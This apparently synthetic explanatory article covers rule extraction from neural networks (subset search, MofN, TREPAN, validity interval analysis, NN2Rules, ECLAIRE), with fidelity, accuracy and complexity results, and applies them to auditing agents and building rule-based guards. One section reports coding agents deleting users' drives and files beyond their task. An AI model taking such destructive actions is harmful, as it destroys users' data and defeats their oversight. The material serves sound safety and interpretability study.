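# Rule extraction from neural networks and what it teaches about turning AI agents into auditable safety constraints

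## What would it mean to turn an agent into rules?

Rule extraction produces if-then rules, a decision tree, a state machine or a program that imitates a trained neural network. Researchers took it up in the late 1980s, mostly for networks that sort cases into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. The same methods apply to agents, meaning programs that observe a situation and choose an action. Once an agent's behaviour is written as rules, an auditor can read it and dispute it. Making the agent follow those rules is harder than it seems, because the rules that describe its behaviour best may be the wrong ones to enforce.

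### A small agent and its policy

A program that clears temporary files from a computer is an example of an agent. For each file, it checks four things: whether the file is in the temporary folder, whether its name ends in .tmp, whether it has gone unopened for 30 days, and whether a running program is using it. It then deletes or keeps the file. Each of these yes-or-no tests is called a predicate, and the function that maps the four answers to an action is the agent's policy.

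A policy can take the form of a neural network. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a plain account of the machinery: layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies the values that reach it by the weights, adds up the products and a constant of its own, and puts the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones on a set of examples. The file-clearing agent needs only one unit. Suppose that training has left it with this sum, where each fact counts as 1 when true and 0 when false:

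score = 4 × (in temporary folder) + 3 × (.tmp name) + 2 × (unopened for 30 days) − 6 × (in use) − 4

The agent deletes a file if its score is above zero. An old .tmp file in the temporary folder scores 5, so the agent deletes it. If a program is using that file, the score is −1 and the agent keeps it.

A rule set expresses a policy as if-then statements. Someone who watched this agent might write, "If the file is in the temporary folder and no program is using it, delete it; otherwise, keep it." A decision tree expresses the same policy as a sequence of questions. The first question is whether the file is in the temporary folder. If it isn't, the agent keeps it. If it is, the next question is whether a program is using it. If so, the agent keeps the file; if not, it deletes it. Each answer leads to another question or an action, and each path from the first question to an action is one rule.

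The afternoon's rule (the "short rule" from here on) only approximates what the network computes. The exact rule, found by checking all sixteen possible combinations of answers, is to delete the file if no program is using it and at least two of the other three facts hold. Conditions of the form "at least m of these n" are common in the field and are called m-of-n expressions. Under the exact rule, the agent will delete an old file with a .tmp name even outside the temporary folder, such as in a documents folder, if no program is using it, because the file still scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1.

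Anyone can do the arithmetic for a single unit. But a typical network of the 1990s already had hundreds or thousands of weights, as Craven notes, and its inner units combined the inputs so that the effect of one input depended on the values of others.

### From hand-written rules to networks and back

Engineers used to write policies like this by hand. Expert systems, programs that reason with rules drawn from human experts, were a leading form of applied artificial intelligence in the 1980s. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) lists the usual complaints that rule-based systems need a great deal of prior knowledge about the problem, adapt poorly when circumstances change, and often end up with a knowledge base that is hard to maintain. Learning from examples avoided the need to write rules by hand. Craven mentions a network that learned to steer a motor vehicle and another that learned to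 recognise genes in DNA sequences, and observes that people often cannot program such tasks explicitly, or can do so only by spending a great deal of time.

But nobody could read the result. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces efforts to fix this to Stephen Gallant, who in 1988 described "connectionist expert systems" that used a neural network as their knowledge base. Gallant added a routine that extracted if-then rules from the network so that the system could explain its inferences. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 distinct methods in 89 papers, with a burst in the 1990s, a decline afterwards and a revival in recent years. All but three of the methods try to describe the whole network rather than a single decision.

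Researchers had different motives for extracting rules from networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, thought that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Safety engineers worried more specifically about certification. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, found no analytical method for certifying a network. Because of this gap, safety-critical industries typically used networks only to give advice, if at all.

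Rule extraction was applied to agents early on. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained a network to dispatch four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and after 60,000 hours of simulated practice it outperformed the best conventional controllers. Craven extracted from it a decision tree that used only four questions, some of them m-of-n expressions, to decide whether a car should stop or carry on. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 percent of situations, depending on the traffic, and most of the disagreements occurred where the network's ratings for stopping and carrying on were about equal. The tree had therefore captured the main structure of the policy. This good result is partly due to the elevator task, since the method does not ensure that disagreements occur where they do little harm.

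### Fidelity and accuracy

That figure of about 90 percent is a measure of fidelity. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the extracted tree gives the same output as the network, and accuracy as the percentage on which it gives the correct output. Zhou writes the definitions as probabilities over a test set. Let R(x) be the output of the rules on case x, N(x) the output of the source network (the network from which the rules came), and h(x) the correct output:

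fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Ten files are enough to pull the two apart. In the table, "right action" is what the computer's owner would want.

| File | In temporary folder | .tmp name | Unopened 30 days | In use | Right action | Network | Short rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old installer scrap | yes | yes | yes | no | delete | delete | delete |
| Yesterday's scratch file | yes | yes | no | no | delete | delete | delete |
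| Old image thumbnail | yes | no | yes | no | delete | delete | delete |
| Browser's working file | yes | yes | no | yes | keep | keep | keep |
| Today's photograph | no | no | no | no | keep | keep | keep |
| Old tax return | no | no | yes | no | keep | keep | keep |
| Thesis chapter saved as .tmp | no | yes | yes | no | keep | delete | keep |
| Old accounts saved as .tmp | no | yes | yes | no | keep | delete | keep |
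| Leftover of today's download | yes | no | no | no | delete | keep | delete |
| Draft rescued from a crash | yes | no | yes | no | keep | delete | delete |

The short rule agrees with the network on seven files, so its fidelity is 70 percent. It is right about nine, so its accuracy is 90 percent. The network itself is right about six. The exact rule, with its "at least two of three", has a fidelity of 100 percent and therefore an accuracy of 60 percent, since it repeats every mistake the network makes. (No rule built from these four predicates could get all ten right. The thumbnail and the rescued draft give identical answers to all four questions, and the owner wants only one of them gone.)

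Zhou argues more generally that when the network is wrong on a new test case, whoever adjusts the rules for that case must lose either accuracy, by matching the network, or fidelity, by matching the correct output. Both scores can rise together only where the network is right. *NN2Rules* (2022) decomposes a network completely into a list of rules, which then has 100 percent fidelity and exactly the network's accuracy on test data. With approximate methods, fidelity can be higher or lower than accuracy. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed with their networks on 94.1 percent of test cases and were correct on 81.8 percent. On the task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene copying starts, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7 percent and were correct on 87.6 percent.

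Both scores also depend on which cases the test includes. Without the last four rows of the table, the short rule would score 100 percent on both fidelity and accuracy, and the results would not show that the agent ever touches a file outside the temporary folder.

### Three uses for extracted rules

Which score matters depends on the purpose of the extraction. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand a network, from rule extraction *using* neural networks, which uses the network as a tool to get good, readable rules. Bewley (2020) applies this distinction to agents in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*

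When the goal is explanation, the network keeps acting and the rules describe what it does. The rules must be faithful to the network and short enough for a person to follow. High accuracy can even be a fault, because a rule that is better than the agent can hide the agent's mistakes. An owner who relied on the short rule would wrongly conclude that the old accounts were in no danger. Bewley compares the extracted model to a scientific instrument for examining the agent, and wants its uncertain regions marked as uncertain instead of smoothed over.

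In replacement, the rules choose the actions and the network is no longer used. Fidelity to the network then has no value of its own. The short rule imitates the file-clearing network poorly but clears files much better, so the owner should install it. For most agents, accuracy can't be scored directly because, as Bewley points out, there is usually no list of correct actions to compare against. One can instead measure how good the outcomes are when the rules are in control. Replacement also helps with safety, because anything an engineer proves about the rules is true of the policy that actually runs.

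Zhou and Bewley both insist on choosing between these two aims. Guarding is a third use, not a compromise between them. The network proposes actions, and the rules can veto them. A guard that also substitutes a safe action for the vetoed one is usually called a shield. The exact rule is useless as a guard because it agrees with the network about every file, so it approves every deletion the network proposes, including the thesis chapter. A guard is useful only if it disagrees with the agent in the right cases.

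Rules used as a guard must catch the forbidden actions, ideally all of them, but they can block some harmless work, as long as it isn't so much that the owner switches them off. Fidelity and accuracy count both kinds of error equally, and they also count cases that a guard never has to decide. The short rule, set to veto any deletion it would not make itself, saves the thesis chapter and the accounts but lets the network delete the rescued draft. Its disagreement with the network over the leftover download lowered its fidelity but has no effect here, because the network proposed to keep that file and there was no deletion to veto.

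An early experiment by Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, comes close to producing the kind of rules a guard needs. Thrun trained a network to predict where the tip of a five-jointed robot arm would be for given joint angles. A position was safe if the tip stayed at or above the table on which the arm stood, a standard that didn't depend on the network's behaviour. The method extracted only rules that it could prove to hold for the network throughout the region they covered. One rule classed a position as safe whenever the second joint angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3, and this alone covered 17.1 percent of all configurations. About eleven rules covered half the space. Progress then slowed because positions near the table needed increasingly narrow rules, and after 10,000 rules 15.6 percent of the space remained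 unclassified. A cautious guard could refuse any movement into that remainder. But the proofs apply only to the network's predictions, so if those are wrong, the arm can still hit the table in a position that a proven rule classes as safe.

### What an agent does and what it may do

"It deletes files in the temporary folder" and "it must never delete files elsewhere" sound like two halves of one thought. As implications they run in opposite directions:

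the file is in the temporary folder and not in use → the agent deletes it

the agent deletes a file → the file is in the temporary folder

The upper line maps a situation to an action and doesn't cover files elsewhere. Adding "otherwise keep it", as the short rule does, covers those files, but only by making another prediction about what the agent will do. When the agent deletes the thesis chapter, that prediction is false, and a careful analyst corrects the rule. The lower line is a constraint, which still applies after the agent violates it, so the agent needs correcting. If an agent never deleted anything, it would satisfy the constraint, but the description would be false.

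The short rule worked well as a guard by luck. It left out deletions outside the temporary folder because nobody saw any during the afternoon of watching. An extraction algorithm that probed the network more thoroughly would have found them and, because it was designed for fidelity, added a branch for them, which would have made the rule a worse guard. Knowing that the branch should be left out requires a safety property, which is a statement, made independently of the agent, of what must never happen.

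Real agents have provided counterexamples. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a photographer who was building a photo-sorting program with Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, in a mode that let the agent run commands without asking. The agent later reported that a command meant to clear the project's cache had targeted the root of the D drive. Until then, "it clears the project cache" could have been an accurate description of everything the agent had done.

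Stating the constraint is not enough either, because a guard needs a reliable test for "elsewhere". Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that redirects to another place on the disk. A file reached through a junction can have a path that begins in the temporary folder but be stored somewhere else, so a guard that checked only the text of the path would allow the deletion. The guard also cannot rely on the agent's judgment of what is temporary. In the case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary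 backup.

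## How are rules extracted from a trained network?

Checking sixteen combinations of answers was enough to find the file-clearing agent's exact rule. But thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and a complete list is impossible if an input can take any value on a scale, as temperature can. So instead of checking every combination, some extraction methods derive rules from the network's weights, while others run the network on chosen cases and learn rules from its outputs. The choice of method affects how long the rules are and what they are likely to miss.

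### How researchers classify the methods

Most surveys sort the methods by a classification that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define its five dimensions as follows. Expressive power is the form of the rules: plain conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", m-of-n expressions, "oblique" conditions that compare weighted sums of inputs, or fuzzy rules with words such as "high" and "low". Translucency is how much the method uses the network's internal workings. Portability is whether the method works on any network or needs a special structure or training procedure. Quality covers accuracy, fidelity, the length of the rules, and whether retraining the network leads to rules that make the same predictions. The last dimension is how much computation the algorithm needs.

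The field's main terms classify extraction methods by translucency, or how much they look inside the network. A decompositional method finds rules for each hidden and output unit, then joins them into rules for the whole network. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and relates its outputs to its inputs. An eclectic method examines the units inside but produces rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. An auditor's choice depends largely on access, since someone who can run an agent but can't obtain its weights can use only pedagogical methods.

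### Subset search

Decompositional methods usually assume that every hidden and output unit is either almost fully on, with an output near 1, or almost fully off, with an output near 0. Each unit then amounts to a yes-or-no rule, as Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, explain. It is on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than its threshold. (The threshold is the unit's own constant with the sign reversed, so the file-clearing unit had a threshold of 4.)

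Take a unit with inputs a, b, c and d, weights 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 0.1, and a threshold of 5. Subset search looks for the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to turn it on. No single input is enough, because the largest weight is 3.1. Among the pairs, a and b add up to 6.0, a and c to 6.1, and b and c to 5.9, while any pair that includes d reaches 3.2 at most. Every set of three contains one of the successful pairs and so adds nothing new. The search ends with three rules:

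if a and b, then on

if a and c, then on

if b and c, then on

The search is hard because n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, since each input can appear as true, appear as false, or be absent. Craven points out that looking at one unit at a time reduces this to 2ⁿ. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards on, so the search can ignore rules that require that input to be false. Likewise, it can ignore rules that require an input with a negative weight to be true. For twenty inputs, this cuts about 3.5 billion candidates to about a million.

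LiMin Fu's 1991 method searches unit by unit in this way and limits the number of conditions in a rule. Saito and Nakano had searched for the same kind of rule in 1988, but they tested each candidate on the whole network. They also capped the number of conditions and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. Relying on those combinations would work poorly for auditing the file-clearing agent. If no training file had a .tmp name and a location outside the temporary folder, the search would never try the combination that puts the thesis chapter at risk. Craven also notes that the cap on conditions could let through overly general rules. If a valid rule required three inputs to be false and the cap allowed only two such conditions, the search might accept a version that left out the third.

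Even a perfect search can't help when the answer itself is enormous. Suppose a unit has twenty inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 9.5. It is on whenever at least ten inputs are on. Written as plain conjunctions, this takes one rule for every way of choosing ten inputs out of twenty:

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Each of these rules covers a case that no other rule covers, so none is redundant. If the search were capped at nine conditions per rule, it would find no rules. The m-of-n expression "10 of these 20" describes the same behaviour.

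### The m-of-n method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists from subset search often concealed expressions of this kind. Their own implementation of subset search, with limits on how many rules it could collect, still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter task. They designed a method, MofN, that looks for groups of interchangeable inputs instead of individual sets. It has six steps, which the four-input unit illustrates:

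1. Cluster links with similar weights. The weights 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 form one group, and 0.1 stays alone.
2. Replace each weight by its group's average, here 3.0 and 0.1.
3. Eliminate groups that make no difference. The first group can contribute 0, 3, 6 or 9, and adding 0.1 never carries the total across 5, so d goes.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights frozen, to repair any damage from the earlier steps. This unit needs no repair.
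5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: on if 3.0 × (number of a, b and c that are true) is more than 5.
6. Simplify where possible. Two true inputs give 6, so the rule becomes "2 of a, b, c".

Some units take several rules to describe. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, four inputs have weight 5.1, three have weight 3.5, and the threshold is 10. The unit is on if two of the heavier inputs are true, if one heavier and two lighter inputs are true, or if all three lighter inputs are true. If simplifying would take more than five such rules, the method keeps the weighted version.

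Grouping reduces the computation from exponential in the number of links per unit to roughly cubic, but it introduces errors that can be hard to spot. If the unit in the worked example had twenty inputs like d, each with weight 0.1, then input a together with all twenty would give 3.1 + 2.0 = 5.1, which turns the unit on. But averaging reduces a's weight to 3.0, which brings the total to exactly 5.0, so the elimination step discards all twenty inputs as irrelevant. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that many low-weight links can add up in this way, and that there is no way to limit the kinds of error that result short of copying the network. A second filter in the elimination step drops any group that never mattered for a training example, so the rules can also lose behaviour that occurs outside the training data.

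The method works best on the networks Towell and Shavlik designed it for. They began with textbook rules about DNA, translated them into a network and trained it to correct the rules. The initial rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. The weights started out in clusters that matched the rules, so they were still fairly clustered after training, and the hidden units kept meanings that a biologist could name. Towell and Shavlik called the extracted promoter rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to follow than the 3,000 links they came from.

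Rules are harder to extract from ordinary networks. Craven objected that their hidden units often take values between on and off, and that a single meaningful feature may be spread over many units. Extracting rules for each unit then produces many uninformative rules. Several groups responded by changing the training, for example by pushing all weights towards −6, 0 or 6 so that each unit would translate directly into a rule. Craven thought this avoided the problem, since the specially trained network may not learn the task as well as the one people wanted explained.

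### TREPAN: learning a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (short for "trees parroting networks") learns to reproduce the network's behaviour from examples, without using its weights. Programs that learn from examples normally have a fixed supply of them, but TREPAN can also label any new case by running the network on it, which makes the network its "oracle". TREPAN first relabels all the training examples with the network's outputs, even where those outputs are wrong.

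It then grows a decision tree from a single leaf. Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before they start another. TREPAN always expands the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the leaf and the network agree. Suppose half of all cases reach leaf A, which agrees with the network 98 percent of the time, and a tenth reach leaf B, which agrees 70 percent of the time. A scores 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and B scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands B. This is a sensible way to spend a limited number of questions if the aim is high average fidelity. It is less sensible for finding dangerous exceptions. A leaf that one case in a thousand reaches, and that is wrong about every one of them, scores only 0.001 and may still be waiting when the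 tree reaches its size limit.

TREPAN needs enough examples that reach a leaf to choose a question for it. Few training examples reach the leaves near the bottom of a tree, so TREPAN generates more, bringing the total to at least 1,000 for each question in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. It picks a random value for each input, based on how often that value occurs in the training data and restricted to values consistent with the answers that lead to the leaf. It then runs the network on the generated example. Because TREPAN picks each input's value separately, it can create combinations that the training data lacked. If a fifth of the training files had .tmp names and half lay outside the temporary folder, about a tenth of the generated files would have both properties, even if no training file had both, and TREPAN would record that the network deletes some of them.

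Craven's later version makes the generated cases more realistic. When the training examples at a leaf differ significantly from those higher in the tree, it estimates the frequencies from that leaf's examples alone. But if none of the file-clearing agent's training files outside the temporary folder had a .tmp name, TREPAN would estimate the frequency of such names at that leaf as zero and stop generating the files that reveal the problem.

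The questions in the tree are m-of-n expressions. TREPAN starts with the single condition that most reduces uncertainty about the network's output. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same ("2 of a, b" becomes "2 of a, b, c") or raising it by one ("3 of a, b, c"), and keeps changes that separate the classes better. The 1995 version keeps only the best expression at each step, while Craven's later version keeps the best two, which makes it less likely to get stuck after a bad start. M-of-n questions can make a tree much smaller. For example, a tree can describe the file-clearing agent exactly with two questions: is a program using the file, and if not, do at least two of the other three facts hold? If each question tested only one fact, the tree would need six.

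TREPAN stops dividing a leaf when the network almost certainly gives one output throughout. Let p be the true share of cases at the leaf with the most common output. The leaf is final once

Pr(p < 1 − ε) < δ

and Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. If every case so far has had the same output, Craven's formula for the number of cases needed is

n = z²(1 − ε) / ε

where z is 1.645 for this level of confidence. That comes to 52 cases. By then TREPAN can be fairly sure that exceptions make up less than 5 percent of the leaf, but not that there are none. An exception that affects one case in a hundred would escape 52 random draws about 59 percent of the time. With 1,000 draws it would almost certainly show up, but one that affects a case in ten thousand would still escape about 90 percent of the time.

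The whole tree also has a size limit, which was 15 questions in the 1995 experiments. Craven's version can use a separate set of cases to choose the most faithful of the successively larger trees. Finally, TREPAN merges branches that all lead to the same output. The trees closely matched the network's outputs on ordinary test data. Because TREPAN needs only those outputs, it works on any classifier.

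### Proving a rule against the network

Sampling can support a rule, but it can't prove that the rule always holds for the network. Thrun addressed this with validity interval analysis, the method behind the robot-arm rules. The method uses the network's weights but produces rules that relate inputs to outputs, so it fits the eclectic category best, although *NN2Rules* lists it as pedagogical.

The method proves rules by contradiction. To prove "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output is above 0.5", it assumes that the inputs lie in those ranges but the output is at most 0.5. It gives every unit an interval of possible values, then narrows the intervals in a forward phase, where the limits on one layer restrict the next, and a backward phase, where the limits on a later layer restrict the one before. Within each layer, it finds the tightest limits by linear programming, which finds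 the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the assumption, so the rule holds for every input it covers.

A tiny network shows why both directions matter. It has one input x between 0 and 1, a hidden unit with the value x, another with the value 1 − x, and an output that adds the two. (This leaves out the function that units normally apply to their sums.) The output is always 1. Working forwards, each hidden unit can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the output is only known to lie between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove that the output is always above 0.5. Working backwards starts by assuming that the output is at most 0.5. Then neither hidden unit can exceed 0.5, so x and 1 − x are both at most 0.5. This is only possible if x = 0.5, but then the output is 1, which contradicts the assumption. The output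 is therefore always above 0.5. An earlier method by Gallant worked only forwards and would have missed this.

When no contradiction appears, the rule may be false, or the method may be too weak to prove it. Linear programming handles each layer of weights separately, so it loses some of the connections between units. The proofs are always sound, but the rules it proves can be narrower than necessary.

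The analysis also needs candidate rules to test. For the robot arm, Thrun started from single positions and widened them step by step for as long as the proof succeeded. Thrun also suggested learning a decision tree from the training data and testing its rules, which would combine the speed of sampling with the certainty of proof. Similarly, the tool *Prophecy* (2025) fits decision trees to the activations of a network's units, checks the resulting rules statistically, and lets the user select some of them for proof. However, Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact rules would exist for every network.

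### Exact extraction and its price

*NN2Rules* works out the network's complete behaviour, so it needs neither sampling nor candidate rules. It relies on the network using rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common type of unit today. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. So for any group of inputs that activate the same units, the network is one linear formula up to its final decision.

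In the paper's example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). There are two hidden units:

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The tomato counts as ripe if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is positive. For a big or medium red tomato, both hidden units give 1, so the total is 1. For a small red tomato both sums are 0, and for a yellow one neither sum is ever positive, so in both cases the total is −1. The network's complete behaviour is "ripe if red and either medium or big".

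The algorithm does this without testing every possible input. For each unit in the first layer, it lists the combinations of input values that guarantee the unit is active or inactive, along with the linear formula that applies to each. For a unit in the next layer, it combines compatible entries from the lists of the units that feed it, adds their formulas, and splits the result again into active and inactive cases. It considers the inputs in a fixed order, which makes the lists much quicker to combine.

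The list of extracted rules can be very long. The networks in the experiments had only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. The table gives the number of rules needed to describe when each network outputs yes.

| Task | Possible combinations of inputs | Exact rules | Exact rules that match any training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 |
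| Contraceptive use | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 |
| Acceptable car | 1,728 | 182 | 163 |

A list of 12,802 rules is too long for a person to read to understand a nine-unit network. It is this long partly because the method takes inputs in a fixed order, which can split one general rule into several specific ones. Keeping only the 553 rules that match training examples makes the list more manageable but gives up the guarantee, and the 12,249 rules left out cover the cases absent from the training data. The full list is the more useful one for a computer that searches the rules for violations of a safety property.

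*NN2Rules* also requires inputs with a fixed set of values, so the experiments sorted every number, such as a person's age, into one of three bins before training. The rules match the network trained on those bins perfectly, but they can't describe a network that responds to exact age.

### Deeper networks

Most of the older decompositional methods assumed a single hidden layer. DeepRED extends them to deep networks by describing each layer in terms of the one before it. A 2026 successor, *xDNN(ASP)*, does this with C5.0, a standard program for learning trees and rules. Given a condition on a unit in a later layer, such as whether its value is below some threshold, C5.0 finds rules that predict that condition from the values in the preceding layer. Linking these rules from layer to layer connects the network's output to its inputs.

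Each link is learned from examples and can be slightly wrong. Thrun warned in the 1990s that approximate methods could accumulate errors in deep networks. As a rough illustration, if each of ten layers had rules that were right 98 percent of the time, and the errors were independent and never cancelled out, the whole chain would be right about 82 percent of the time. The length of the rules is also a problem. A later method, ECLAIRE, scales better than its predecessors while keeping its rules readable, according to *Bern2Edge* (2026). In *Bern2Edge*'s own method, networks learn the shape of each unit's response curve as well as the weights, and those shapes are used to decide where one rule ends and the next begins.

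Other researchers build networks that are easy to translate from the start. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, use a type of deep network originally developed for formal verification, from which they can extract an exact set of rules. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks whose units correspond to operations in a logic with degrees of truth, so that under certain conditions the trained network is itself a formula. *NN2Rules* extracts rules from a finished network without any loss of fidelity, at least when the inputs are categories, so the 2026 paper goes too far in claiming that extraction after training leaves "an irreducible fidelity gap". But designing the network for translation could make the rules shorter. Craven's old objection still applies to these designs, which don't help someone who has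 to audit an existing agent trained in the ordinary way.

### How hard the problem is

Better algorithms can reduce this computation only to a point. Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, studied the question when many of the methods were still new, and Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives precise results for checking a rule after extraction. They use the notion of NP-hardness. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and none exists unless P = NP.

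Wurm's proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem. Each 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses with three conditions each, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Wurm shows how to turn any such puzzle into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 if its inputs solve the puzzle and otherwise stays below 1. The rule "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds for this network exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so an efficient way to check rules would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

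Finding a counterexample to a rule is NP-hard, even though checking a proposed counterexample is easy. Establishing that a rule has no counterexample is co-NP-complete. The result covers rules with plain ranges, oblique rules and m-of-n rules, and it holds even for very simple networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had made one. The result helps explain why Thrun had to accept a method whose proofs sometimes fail. It concerns the worst case, and particular networks and rules can be easy to check, as many of the robot-arm rules were.

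Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them at once, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that the rules determine the output for every input. With ReLU networks, these questions are at least as hard as checking a single rule. Neither question arises for a decision tree, because each input follows one path to one leaf. But each path is a rule about the network, and checking that the network obeys it for every input is still NP-hard.

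## How closely do extracted rules match the network?

Such proofs are often infeasible, so researchers usually measure fidelity on a sample of cases. Published figures for small networks are often above 90 percent. But the remaining disagreements tend to occur on inputs the network gets wrong, and a high average is weak evidence that the rules match the network on rare or unfamiliar inputs.

### TREPAN on four data sets

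Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and no tree could have more than 15 questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average questions per tree | Network errors that the tree repeats |
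|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 58% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 83% |

The trees were also better classifiers than those that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, built from the training examples alone. C4.5 was less accurate on all four tasks, and its protein-coding tree needed 155 questions where TREPAN's needed 10. (Even with m-of-n questions, TREPAN's tree listed only 36 conditions in total.)

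The last column can be calculated because there are only two possible outputs, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the promoter task they disagree on 14.3 percent of cases, so both are right on (90.6 + 87.6 − 14.3) / 2 = 81.95 percent. They agree on 85.7 percent, which leaves 3.75 percent where both are wrong. The network is wrong on 9.4 percent of cases, so the tree repeats about 40 percent of its errors. The tree gets the rest right, so someone who studied it to learn where the network fails would miss most of the failures.

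*NN2Rules* measured the same thing directly, using a simplified TREPAN that learned only from the training examples. On the task of judging whether a car is acceptable, the tree agreed with the network on 95.1 percent of all test cases but on only 38.5 percent of those the network got wrong. The lower figure probably rests on very few cases (five out of thirteen would give 38.5 percent). On the other three tasks, agreement was between 93.6 and 98.4 percent overall, and between 85.5 and 90.4 percent on the network's errors. Such a gap is to be expected, because a network's errors often come from patterns that the training data barely covers, and a tree trained on the same data also has few examples of those patterns to learn from.

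### Deep networks

DeepRED and its improved version, REM-D, link the layers by replacing one condition at a time. The replacements multiply, so the rule sets can become enormous. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE to avoid this. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's final output directly from that layer's values. It then treats each rule's condition as a whole and learns rules that predict from the inputs when it holds. The resulting rules vote on the output.

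The table compares ECLAIRE with REM-D and a plain black-box method that runs C5.0 on inputs labelled with the network's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | Hidden layers | ECLAIRE | REM-D | Black-box C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number puzzle | 3 | 91.4% (87) | 88.2% (3,337) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, subtype by antibody staining | 2 | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (1,573) | 93.0% (22) |
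| Breast cancer, subtype by tissue | 2 | 89.4% (30) | 89.4% (71) | 89.3% (13) |
| Particle detection, MAGIC data | 3 | 87.4% (396) | 81.1% (3,617) | 85.4% (58) |
| Particle detection, MiniBooNE data | 5 | 94.6% (1,485) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.1% (151) |
| Recognising 26 letters | 2 | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.0% (13,144) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE was usually more faithful than REM-D, but looking inside the network often gained little over the black-box method. Black-box C5.0 came within two percentage points of ECLAIRE on the breast cancer and particle tasks, with less than half as many rules, and did better than ECLAIRE on the letter task. A variant of ECLAIRE that also learned directly from the inputs reached 64.7 percent on the letter task with 1,842 rules, while the network recognised 95 percent of the letters correctly.

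The puzzle shows when the inner layers do help. Each case consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if exactly one of the first two rounds up to 1. A tree-learning program such as C5.0 chooses one test at a time, and neither number alone helps predict the answer. With 1,000 examples, C5.0 found no useful first test and gave every case the same default answer. The network had already learned to combine the two numbers, so ECLAIRE could find the pattern in its hidden layers. A black-box extraction could likewise miss a hazard that arises only when two individually harmless conditions coincide.

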